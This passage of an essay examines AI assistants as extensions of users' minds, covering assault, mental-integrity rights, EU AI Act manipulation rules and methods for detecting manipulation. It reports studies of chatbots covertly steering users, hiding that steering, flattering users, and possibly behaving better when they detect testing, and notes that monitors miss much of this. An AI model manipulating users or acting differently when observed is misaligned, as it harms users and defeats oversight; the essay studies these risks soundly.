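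Telakivi and colleagues separate two questions that the example treats as one: whether a tool is part of a person's cognition, and whether it is part of that person as an agent. They argue that responsibility requires the ability to understand moral reasons and regulate one's behaviour by them, and that such a tool can strengthen or weaken this ability. They describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch that warns him of an anxiety attack gives him more control over what he does. Janet's system may give her less control if it hides that a candidate's gender affected the score. Janet is then less to blame for a particular rejection, but she may still be to blame for relying on a system she couldn't examine.

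Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry that developers will take advantage of the extended view. Software licences already tend to put responsibility on users, and a developer could answer every complaint by saying the decision was the user's own. They also warn that if regulators restrict only autonomous systems, companies may avoid the rules by using people as extended "zombies". Janet would be one if her employer kept her only so that a human officially made each decision.

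The provider's continuing control is a good reason not to excuse developers so readily. Suppose Janet tested the system for a year and found it fair, and then an unannounced update made it biased. On the extended view, the provider changed her judgement without her consent, so it can hardly deny responsibility for the decisions she then made. On the embedded view, it supplied a faulty tool to someone who had good reason to trust it. Either way, most of the blame belongs to the provider, at least until Janet has had a fair chance to notice which candidates have stopped getting interviews.

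## What protection an extended mind is owed

If the update that biased Janet's system also damaged part of her mind, a refund for a faulty product seems inadequate. Some philosophers would treat deliberate damage to such a system as an assault on its user. Others would protect the system under a claimed right to mental integrity, which would forbid interfering with someone's mind without their consent. Existing law protects users in other ways, most of which don't depend on whether the system is part of the user's mind.

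### Damage to a device as assault

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, ask readers to imagine that someone has scrambled everything they organise their lives with, including their diary, contacts, photos, reminders and research notes. They suggest that this might feel less like damaged property than like an assault. Their argument has two premises:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for that person's mental and other faculties is personal assault.
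2. External devices can partly constitute a person's mental faculties if the person has integrated them in the right way.

It follows that intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

Carter and Palermos support their first premise by citing a British judge, Lord Hobhouse, who counted as bodily injury any damage to the parts of a victim's body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They think this wording concerns what a part does, not what it is made of. But Hobhouse wrote "parts of his body", while they wrote "a part of a person" in their premise. Someone can accept that injuring a brain is bodily injury and still deny that a laptop is part of anyone's body. Carter and Palermos expect the reply that nobody who wrote such a definition had gadgets in mind. They answer that philosophy and technology have both advanced since then, which is a better reason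 to change the law than to think it already implies their conclusion.

For the second premise, they require continuous two-way interaction instead of Clark and Chalmers's four extension conditions. The person and device must keep affecting each other, and nobody can divide the process into separate contributions. Someone who adjusts a telescope while looking through it meets this requirement, but a phone number on a SIM card doesn't, because the influence runs only one way. Otto's notebook would qualify only if he leafed back and forth and wrote in it all day.

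Inga's writing assistant easily qualifies because it responds to what she types and affects what she types next. A stored note that nobody looks at for months is much more like the number on the SIM card. The assault argument therefore supports protecting generated content more than stored content, which is odd because the stored note is closer to Otto's original case.

In another of Carter and Palermos's examples, two people install an application containing a hacker's malicious code, which wrecks both their laptops. One person's laptop is new. The other person has spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and notifications on his until he can work on it fluently. They conclude that only the second person is a victim of assault. However, the hacker did the same thing to both people with the same intention, and couldn't have known how much either of them relied on a laptop to think. Carter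 and Palermos also describe assault as the actual or intended use of force without consent. Malicious code doesn't use force in any ordinary sense, and secretly editing a stored note is even less like using force.

Carter and Palermos are more persuasive about Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born unable to see colour. He wears an "eyeborg", a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. At a demonstration in 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged only the device, leaving Harbisson hearing the wrong sound for every colour. They argue that calling this property damage would show a prejudice in favour of biological material. Pulling at something fixed to a man's skull is assault whether or not the device counts as part of him, so a hacker scrambling his colours remotely would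 be a cleaner test. Even then, "property damage" seems a poor description of what the hacker did to him.

### Replacements, pain and labels

An obvious objection is that a laptop, unlike a brain, can be replaced. Carter and Palermos reply that, by that reasoning, maiming someone would become mere property damage once bionic limbs worked as well as natural ones. That is a good reply, but backups strengthen the objection. Carter and Palermos concede that, for now, damaging a laptop may not be assault if its user can restore everything to a new one within hours. They then turn to the online accounts and backups themselves, and conclude that the companies holding them may owe their users much more than people have assumed. They also expect future devices to adapt physically to their owners, who might then need "technotherapy" after losing one, much as people need physiotherapy after an accident.

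The move to online accounts suits AI assistants because the provider holds both the notes and the model, and the users who lost GPT-4o had no spare copy. But a backup doesn't help someone who doesn't know about an edit. If Otto doesn't know his notebook was changed, he has no reason to restore the correct address, even though he could do it quickly.

Another objection is that damaging a device doesn't hurt anyone the way damaging a body does. Carter and Palermos answer that assault doesn't require pain, since a sexual attack on an unconscious person is clearly assault. This shows that a particular assault can be painless, but it doesn't fully answer someone who thinks bodies have special protection because they belong to creatures that can feel. Unlike a laptop, an unconscious person is still such a creature.

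Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that the account of extension used to support the notion of extended assault is open to the charge of cognitive bloat in a way that earlier critics overlooked. Ruiz Rivera adds that the account conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking happens wholly in the brain. Even setting these problems aside, Ruiz Rivera argues, the notion of extended assault either only relabels the damage or rests on the mistaken idea that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the moral right against property damage.

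I find the second half of that dilemma convincing. A shove in a queue is an assault, and burning the only copy of a novel that someone has worked on for ten years is property damage, but the fire is much worse because what matters is how much the victim loses. Carter and Palermos could answer that the law treats assault as a separate kind of offence, regardless of the ethics. Ruiz Rivera also doubts that the extended mind can reliably ground legal protection, and the two laptops illustrate the difficulty, because a court would have to find out how fluently each victim had worked. Carter and Palermos claim only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

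Even if the assault argument succeeds, it is mainly about breaking things. An assistant that someone has edited to mislead its user may still work perfectly, and the edit may do no harm if its content is true.

### Mental integrity beyond the brain

A right to mental integrity fits such cases better, and it already has some basis in law. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone "the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity", and the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities has a similar article. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) notes that these texts don't explain what mental integrity is. Most scholars who defend the right seem to assume that the mind is in the brain. The paper examines what would follow if the mind extended beyond the brain, but doesn't argue that it does.

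They think nobody should dispute that intentionally altering someone's mental states by physically altering whatever those states consist in is a form of interference. If Otto's beliefs consist partly in ink, tearing the page with the museum's address out of his notebook interferes with his mind just as chemically altering Inga's memory would interfere with hers. The right against such interference then extends beyond the brain. Tampering with a smartphone can infringe it as seriously as tampering with a brain, so brain implants and similar technologies no longer pose a unique threat to it. Brain surgery may still be worse overall, because it can also infringe the right to bodily integrity.

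They also conclude that the right may protect some implants. Rita Leggett, whom the medical literature calls Patient R, had an implant that warned her of coming epileptic seizures. She came to feel inseparable from the device. After several years, the manufacturer ran into financial trouble and made her have it removed, which caused her lasting distress. That distress may mean the removal infringed her mental integrity even if her mind was only in her brain. Tesink and colleagues argue that if the implant was part of her mind, removing it was itself an infringement, and the distress made it worse.

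They apply the same reasoning to prison. A prisoner loses his phone and much else that he thinks with, so imprisonment could infringe his mental integrity even if he never feels worse. Some readers will take this as a reason to reform prisons and others as a reason to doubt the extended mind. Either way, a right this broad can't be absolute. Courts would often have to let other interests override it, and they would need a way to grade infringements so that these exceptions didn't weaken the right's protection of the brain.

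### Harm or control

Scholars also disagree about what the right protects people from, and *On Neurorights* contrasts two definitions. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno define it as protection from harmful manipulation of mental activity. Andrea Lavazza defines it as mastery of one's own mental states, so that nobody may read or alter them without consent. Suppose the museum has moved and someone secretly corrects the address in Otto's assistant. On the extended view, this violates the right under Lavazza's definition, but it is hard to see how it does under Ienca and Andorno's, which requires harm.

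*The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) follows Ienca and Andorno in assigning control over one's own mind to a separate right, cognitive liberty. On this view, an influence violates mental integrity if it is significant, bypasses the person's reasoning, happens without informed consent, and causes mental harm, meaning suffering or the loss of a mental capacity. Secretly correcting one address in Otto's notebook would then violate at most his cognitive liberty, and only if the change is significant enough. Cassinadri admits that nobody has found a clear threshold for significance.

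### When the device is the manipulator

If an assistant that forms part of a user's mind is also misleading her, a right that forbids others to interfere with the assistant would protect the manipulation too. The discussion above does not settle what to do in that case.

Cassinadri proposes giving the right two layers. The first protects the biological person from harmful influences that bypass her reasoning, including those from a device that is part of her mind. The second protects the device from interference by others. If the two conflict, the first has priority, because a device has moral standing only through the person it belongs to and undermines the basis of that standing when it manipulates her.

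Giving the biological part priority on moral grounds is consistent with thinking that the mind extends beyond it. A surgeon can think that a patient's hand and heart are equally parts of the body and still save the heart first.

The ranking is harder to apply than it sounds. Cassinadri describes "Cloud-Otto", who relies on a smartphone connected to his own online store of information. Suppose his assistant holds ten years of names, appointments and directions, but also steers him towards an expensive pharmacy that pays for referrals. The first layer requires someone to stop the steering. The provider may be the only one who can, but the second layer forbids it from changing the assistant without asking him. Cassinadri's ranking allows the provider to make the change anyway, which seems right.

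But the provider may be able to stop the steering only by withdrawing the assistant. Cloud-Otto would then lose most of his memory to save a few dollars a month, and Cassinadri counts the loss of a mental capacity as a harm in its own right. The ranking determines which interest comes first but not how much of the other we may sacrifice for it. It needs a further rule that whoever removes the manipulation should take away as little else as possible. Without that rule, a provider that wanted to retire a costly model could justify it as protecting the people who depend on it.

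We also can't simply ask the user whether the device is part of her. Another participant in Leggett's trial, Patient S, had the same kind of implant. She had previously "pretended that [her epilepsy] didn't really exist", and the device made her feel sick all the time and not in control of what she would do. Cassinadri concludes that the right extends to a closely integrated device only if the person has taken it up as part of herself and can reflect on whether it serves her aims and values. Leggett met these conditions, but Patient S did not.

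This seems a fair way to distinguish the two patients, but it could go wrong with an AI assistant. People would embrace an assistant that flattered them and might resent one that kept reminding them of an unwelcome diagnosis. The requirement of reflection is supposed to correct for this, but a user may, like Paul, be reflecting with values that the influence has already changed. She might sincerely object to any change, and whoever enforced the first layer would have to overrule her for her own good. It would be less drastic to switch off the suspect influence for a while, leave her records alone, and then ask her again, though this would help only if the influence wears off.

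### Whether a separate right adds anything

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, doubt that we need a right to mental integrity. They argue that existing concepts, such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, harm and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, already explain what is wrong with most violations. They also argue that some definitions are so broad that people would violate the right constantly, which would trivialise the serious cases. Counting phones and notebooks as parts of the mind would presumably make the right even easier to violate. Another objection is that talk of rights puts too much weight on consent, as if any influence were acceptable once the person had agreed to it. This objection applies to AI assistants, since users often accept the terms of service without reading them.

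Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* answers both main objections by comparing mental integrity with the integrity of a body or a territory. On this view, rights to integrity protect a boundary because some system inside it has to stay integrated. Crossing the boundary without consent is not always a trespass, so the right to mental integrity needn't forbid people to influence or interpret one another. Aas also argues that the mind's boundary differs from those that define our rights over our bodies, selves and lives, so the right may give protection that more familiar rights can't.

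Aas's proposal would probably excuse an assistant update that adds a few bank holidays, since Otto's memory and plans would still fit together. It would count more heavily against an update that introduced unnoticed contradictions into his records. But Aas acknowledges that the right still needs to be fully specified. For an assistant, that means deciding whether the boundary includes Otto's records or only Otto himself.

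To test whether the right is superfluous, we need a case that the familiar concepts miss. One candidate is a provider that edits Otto's records overnight and reverses the edit before he wakes. The provider hasn't harmed or deceived him, and it has lawful access to the records, so privacy doesn't obviously explain the complaint either. On the extended view, he can still complain that the provider controlled what he believed. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel could call this a complaint about autonomy, and I think they would be right. A separate right might still be useful in law, because a value as broad as autonomy gives courts little guidance. *Consent in flux* reports a more sceptical view from Bublitz, who argues that existing rights can deal with many of these concerns.

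### The European ban on manipulative AI

The most direct law on the subject is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose first prohibition covers harmful manipulation. The article has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which must be met for this prohibition to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on how to interpret the Act.

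The table applies the conditions to two cases. In the first, a provider secretly changes the museum's address in Otto's assistant from 53rd Street to 51st Street, because a café there wants more passing customers. In the second, a provider biases Inga's writing assistant in favour of standardised tests.

| Condition | Secret edit to Otto's record | Biased suggestions to Inga |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes | Yes |
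| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, if it gives Otto the false address as his own note | Arguably |
| The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect | Probably | Doubtful |
| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | No | Not to Inga |

Otto's case fails only the last condition, since a wasted walk is not a significant harm. If the provider had changed the recorded dose of his heart medicine, the case would probably meet all four. Regulators could act before he took the wrong dose, because the ban requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely. But they would assess what he was likely to do and suffer, not the state of his record overnight. The ban therefore works the same way whether or not the record is part of his mind. It doesn't cover a secret edit that is true, or one that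 somebody reverses before he wakes.

Inga's case is harder to classify. She can see every suggestion, so they aren't subliminal in the ordinary sense. However, the European Commission also counts a technique as subliminal if a person doesn't notice its effect on her opinions. One of its examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. A stream of true points on one side of a question seems similar. The third condition requires a substantial effect that leads someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, but the writing experiments measured changes in opinion, not what participants did afterward.

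Even if a regulator accepted all that, it would still have to find significant harm, and Inga has suffered none. The Commission accepts that harm to individuals can combine with wider harm to society, but it requires the individual effects to be material and significant in each case. A provider that slightly shifted millions of people's opinions could therefore escape the ban, although this may be the most consequential thing a biased assistant could do. If the suggestions steered Theodore's retirement savings into bad funds, the financial harm could bring them under the ban.

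The Act doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them gets good ratings from people during training. The Act's approach is much closer to the idea that an influence can be manipulative because it exists to move people than to Noggle's account, which requires someone to be attempting to manipulate. However, a provider is not liable under this ban for incidental manipulation if it took appropriate precautions. Invented facts may also fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. The museum that LLM-Otto's chatbot made up would probably fall outside it on these grounds.

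Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. This standard suits people who use an assistant casually better than people who endorse its answers automatically. But the Commission allows regulators to consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to them. A second prohibition in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it might protect Otto better because he has Alzheimer's disease.

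Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should read the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are so severe. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

### Consumer and data law

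Lesser wrongs may still break other laws. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead an average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision she would not otherwise have made. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone was misled, and the Commission points out that a company can mislead people even with accurate information, depending on how it presents it. The directive could cover undisclosed sponsorship in a cooking assistant without proof of significant harm. It doesn't help Inga, because she isn't buying anything.

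Data protection law is more useful for stored content. A note about an identifiable user is personal data, so anyone who processes it needs a legal basis and must treat the user fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that data protection law and the EU's Digital Services Act already regulate manipulation that uses personal data or happens on online platforms. A provider that secretly rewrote Otto's note to please a café would struggle to defend the edit as fair, even though the harm is too slight for Article 5. Data protection law therefore comes closest to protecting the record, but it does so because the record is about Otto, not because it is part of him. Proving that the provider made the edit is a separate problem.

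### Devices as parts of people

When Carter and Palermos wrote in 2016, no legal precedent treated harm to a person's gadgets as assault. None of the nearest examples in the literature treats a device as part of its user. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction that relied on evidence police had found by searching an arrested man's phone without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the case was about who may search a phone, and Roberts was commenting on how attached people are to their phones.

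In 2004, Harbisson persuaded the British passport agency to let him wear the eyeborg in his photograph by arguing that it was part of his body. Carter and Palermos take this as official recognition of his claim. That is a lot to infer from a decision about a photograph, and the decision doesn't show how a criminal court would treat someone who broke the device.

Chile has gone further towards protecting devices. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* describes a bill that the Senate approved in December 2020, which included a right to control the functions of any device connected to one's brain. That right would have suited Leggett, though her complaint was that she lost the device altogether. It wouldn't obviously cover an assistant on a phone, because the assistant reaches its user's brain only through her eyes and ears.

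Lawmakers could also reinterpret existing rights instead of adding new ones. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council leans towards this approach for technologies that act on the brain. Someone in Otto's position could try invoking Article 3 of the EU Charter, which protects mental integrity without defining it. To apply the article to his records, a court would have to find either that they are part of his mind or that altering them can damage his mental integrity even if they are not.

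## What oversight could detect

A court could apply these rights, or a regulator could apply the European ban, only after someone discovered that an assistant was interfering with its user. The user would have difficulty discovering this. If Otto trusts his assistant as he trusts his memory, he will take a false address stored in it for something he knows. An investigator who reads his conversations may not notice the interference either, because a reply that names the wrong street looks much like one that names the right street.

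### Complaints and transcripts

People complain only about influence they notice, and they seem to notice little of it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, picked at random, counted as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards those books, 61.2 per cent chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of people whose search page listed sponsored books near the top. Only 22.3 per cent of the people the chatbot steered reported any bias. In another group, where the chatbot was also told to hide the steering, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book and only 14.6 per cent reported any bias.

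People may even like the influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A provider that relied on ratings would tend to miss such conversations, as OpenAI missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

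Reading transcripts catches crude manipulation, such as threats or invented facts. It works badly when each suggestion is harmless by itself. The points that Inga's writing assistant suggested were true but one-sided, and an investigator who checks each one separately will find nothing wrong.

Readers also disagree about which manipulative tactics a chatbot reply contains. While developing the warning system described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When a language model was given the same task, its agreement with the two researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11.

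Even a tool that reliably detects manipulative tactics might not show which conversations changed someone's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. Some chatbots had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 just before and just after the conversation. The researchers scored every conversation with nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and deception.

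Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's new rating from the old one and the transcript, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points. The standard deviation of the belief changes was about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody would have been almost as accurate.

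Detectors can still supply evidence of attempts to manipulate people, though they are a poor guide to how much anyone's beliefs changed. On Noggle's account, manipulation is an attempt, so an assistant's provider could be at fault for instructing it to frighten people even if nobody believed the assistant.

### A record of every change

The best evidence about stored content is a log that records the time of each change, the old and new text, and the person or program responsible. Otto's log might show that a maintenance program replaced "53rd" with "51st" at two in the morning and changed it back at five. A survey of Otto's opinions could not reveal this, because he never read the false address. The log is equally useful whether or not his records are part of his mind.

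If the provider keeps the only copy of the log, it can change a note and then change the log to match. Otto's device could keep a second copy, or an outside body could keep a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the entry. The outside body could then check the log without reading Otto's notes.

A log may still attribute a note to the wrong author. If a company hides a note in a web page and an assistant saves it while reading the page at Otto's request, the log might record Otto as the author. The log should therefore also record what the assistant was reading when it saved the note.

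Logs reveal much less about generated content, since a provider can change the model or its hidden instructions without changing any notes. The provider could log those changes too, but outsiders would need to see them. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Even someone who knows what changed may not know how it affects people, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

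### Comparing versions at random

To find out how a change to an assistant affects people's beliefs, a provider can randomly assign users to one of two versions and ask both groups the same questions before and after they use it. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a large difference in how the two groups' beliefs change is probably due to the difference between the versions.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. A common approximation is

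$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 16 reflects two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$ is about 15.7. The 2 is there because the averages of both groups are uncertain.

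For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the rule gives 1,600 people per group. For 0.05 it gives 6,400, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. With the spread of belief changes that Shen and colleagues found, these effects would be about 2.2 and 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. DISARM planned for a much larger effect of 0.35 and calculated that it needed about 130 people per group, which is also what the rule gives.

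A shift of one point hardly matters to one person, but it might decide a close referendum if millions of people shared it. A large provider could easily find 12,800 users to test for a shift this small, but few outside researchers could.

The largest published experiments on manipulation by an AI model come close to that size. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants said what they thought of a public policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. Two groups then discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example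 by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In both groups that talked to it, the model had a hidden goal of winning people over to one side. In one group it was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other it was instead told not to deceive anyone.

Talking to the model generally changed people's beliefs about policy and finance more than reading the cards did. The results for health were weaker. On that topic, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned towards, and only the model with manipulative instructions was better than the cards at reversing beliefs. Results also varied by country: India's differed significantly from Britain's or the United States' in 22 of 24 comparisons.

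In the policy conversations, the researchers found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model given manipulative instructions, compared with 8.8 per cent from the model without them. But the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change. Counting tactics would therefore have been a poor way to judge these models' influence, as it was in Shen and colleagues' study.

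A randomized comparison gives good evidence that an assistant changed people's beliefs, but it doesn't establish that the assistant manipulated them, because a version that explained the evidence better would also change beliefs. Google DeepMind's researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

An average can also hide a large effect. Suppose a flattering assistant makes both supporters and opponents of the death penalty more certain of their views. The average opinion may not change, although nearly everyone has become more extreme. Researchers can detect this by also comparing how far people moved in either direction. To detect a bias that both versions share, they need to add a group that uses neither.

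A provider that ran such tests on users without asking them would be changing their beliefs to find out whether it could. This might itself interfere with their minds on the extended view, and it is a good reason to use volunteers on either view.

### Telling people and asking again

A belief that depends on hidden influence may weaken once the person learns about the influence. In the DISARM experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw labels on its manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the labels, compared with 3.3 points with them.

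This worked much better than researchers' warnings about biased writing assistants. One possible reason is that the labels identified particular phrases and their purpose. Another is that people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. If the figures are accurate, most of the chatbot's influence depended on people not recognising it, as the hidden-influence account of manipulation would predict. An outside overseer couldn't easily copy the method, though. The researchers based the labels on the chatbot's own plan for each reply because they had found that software that analysed only the text was unreliable.

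Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take a dollar instead, then explained the experiment, identified the promoted books, and let them choose again. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. These groups included one whose members knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and saw those books labelled as sponsored. Those who still kept the book may have liked it, or may not have believed that the chatbot had influenced them.

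Some of those who changed their minds may have just been annoyed to learn about the sponsorship. In another group, the chatbot had listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Sponsorship made little difference to what these people chose, with 26.8 per cent picking a sponsored book, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Yet the share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points when they learned about the sponsorship. To separate annoyance from second thoughts, researchers would need to tell a comparison group about a bias that their assistant never had, which would mean deceiving them for at least a few minutes.

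As with Paul's implanted values, a belief that survives disclosure could still be the product of manipulation.

### Taking the assistant away

Researchers could also ask randomly chosen volunteers to stop using their assistants for a month, and compare their opinions with those of volunteers who kept their assistants. Without her assistant, Inga should still be able to defend her view of standardised tests if she had thought it through, but she might have little to say if the assistant had supplied each argument as she needed it.

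But Theodore would also have little to say about his pension after a month without his adviser even if it were perfectly honest. Removing the adviser mainly measures how much he depends on it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender partly by what its user loses without it, so removing any extender, even a good one, should produce a loss in this test.

Losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters when people needed the skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Some of the conversations they analysed come closer to that kind of loss. Users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and seem to have sent them almost unchanged. These people might not know what to write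 without Claude, but that wouldn't show anyone had manipulated them.

A lack of change is just as hard to interpret. Most of the students Risko and colleagues tested remembered a planted word without the file, so a false belief can outlast its source. A well-founded belief can too. Shen and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the change lasted after the conversations ended.

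On the extended view, removing the assistant also takes away part of the person whose opinion the researchers want to know, and it may distress her, as losing her implant distressed Rita Leggett. On the embedded view, she is the same person without a tool, but she may be just as distressed.

### Varying the evidence and the provider's interest

An assistant that responds to reasons should change its advice when the evidence changes, but not when the provider's income does. A tester can check this by varying the two separately. Suppose Theodore's AI adviser must recommend fund A or fund B. The tester gives it documents that make either A or B the better choice. In half the trials the provider earns a commission on A, and in the other half it earns nothing from either fund. The table gives invented figures for how often the adviser recommends A.

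| | Commission on A | No commission |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours A | 90% | 60% |
| Evidence favours B | 50% | 20% |

Varying only the evidence changes the figure by 40 percentage points, with or without a commission. Varying only the commission changes it by 30 points, whichever fund is better. An adviser influenced only by the evidence would have the same figures in both columns.

The tester needs all four combinations, with the evidence favouring fund A or not and with A paying a commission or not. If A paid a commission only when it was the better fund, the adviser would recommend it 90 per cent of the time when the evidence favoured it and 20 per cent of the time when the evidence didn't. The whole 70-point difference would appear to be a response to the evidence, although the commission accounts for 30 of those points.

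A test of accuracy could miss the bias completely. Suppose funds A and B are each the better one half the time. Without a commission, the adviser is right in 60 per cent of cases when A is better and 80 per cent when B is better, an average of 70 per cent. With the commission, it is right in 90 per cent of cases when A is better and 50 per cent when B is better, again an average of 70 per cent, but more of its mistakes are now recommendations of A, the fund that pays the commission.

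This test is also cheap to run because it needs no human volunteers. With 100 trials of each combination, the margin of error on the 30-point effect would be about 8 points either way. The tester could then repeat the trials with different wording, products and invented customers.

Researchers have run parts of this test on real models. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it. This is the case where only the provider's interest favours A. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that a short request for a table, which takes no technical skill, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Salvi and colleagues separated merit from interest in another way, by choosing the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no better or worse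 than the others.

The method works only for interests the tester knows about and can switch on and off. A commission mentioned in an assistant's instructions is easy to remove. If training has made an assistant agreeable because agreement keeps people talking, there is no instruction to delete, and the tester would need a second model trained differently. An assistant might also behave better if it can tell it is being tested. The method measures the adviser's recommendations, not what Theodore does with them, so it works best alongside a randomized comparison of real users.

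The figures measure the failure that Gorin and Renzo describe, in which an influence doesn't follow the reasons. They don't show whether the adviser manipulates anyone, because a human adviser might respond to evidence and commissions in the same proportions, and a customer who knew about the commission could allow for it.

### What laboratories and the law look for

Google DeepMind now tests new models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its framework for managing severe risks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. Google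 DeepMind (2026) says it based its manipulation tests on its experiments with human participants. Other developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have mentioned manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies manipulation as a form of misuse, along with cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. This classification suits a propagandist who uses a model to manipulate the public, but it fits less well when the provider itself favours a sponsor, or when an assistant's agreeable manner gradually changes its users' opinions. Either could affect a great many people without coming near a threshold designed for severe harm.

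*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that the EU's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and Article 5 of the Act applies only if significant harm occurs or is likely. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers, so Google DeepMind used invented funds, invented supplements and small bonuses. A regulator would have to infer from results like these what happens when people risk their savings or health. The differences between subjects and countries make that inference weak unless the test closely resembles the case.

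A regulator could learn more by demanding logs and running the test with evidence and commissions itself. Neither requires putting volunteers at risk, but both require access that providers don't normally give outsiders.

### The missing baseline

The belief experiments measure people's views before they talk to the assistant. Someone who has used an assistant every day for five years can't give an answer from before its influence began. Suppose Inga's assistant has favoured standardised tests all that time. A "before" rating taken today would already include most of its effect on her views. If another month of use added nothing, the experiment would find no influence.

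Comparing her with people who have never used an assistant wouldn't solve this, since they probably differ from her in age, work and trust in technology. Letters she wrote five years ago might help, but people change their minds over five years for many other reasons.

Researchers could do better with new users by recording their opinions before they start using the assistant, randomly assigning them different versions of it, and following them for years. They could ask long-term users about something new, such as a law proposed last week. But Inga's opinion of a new law on schools would still depend on her opinions about testing, which the assistant may have shaped.

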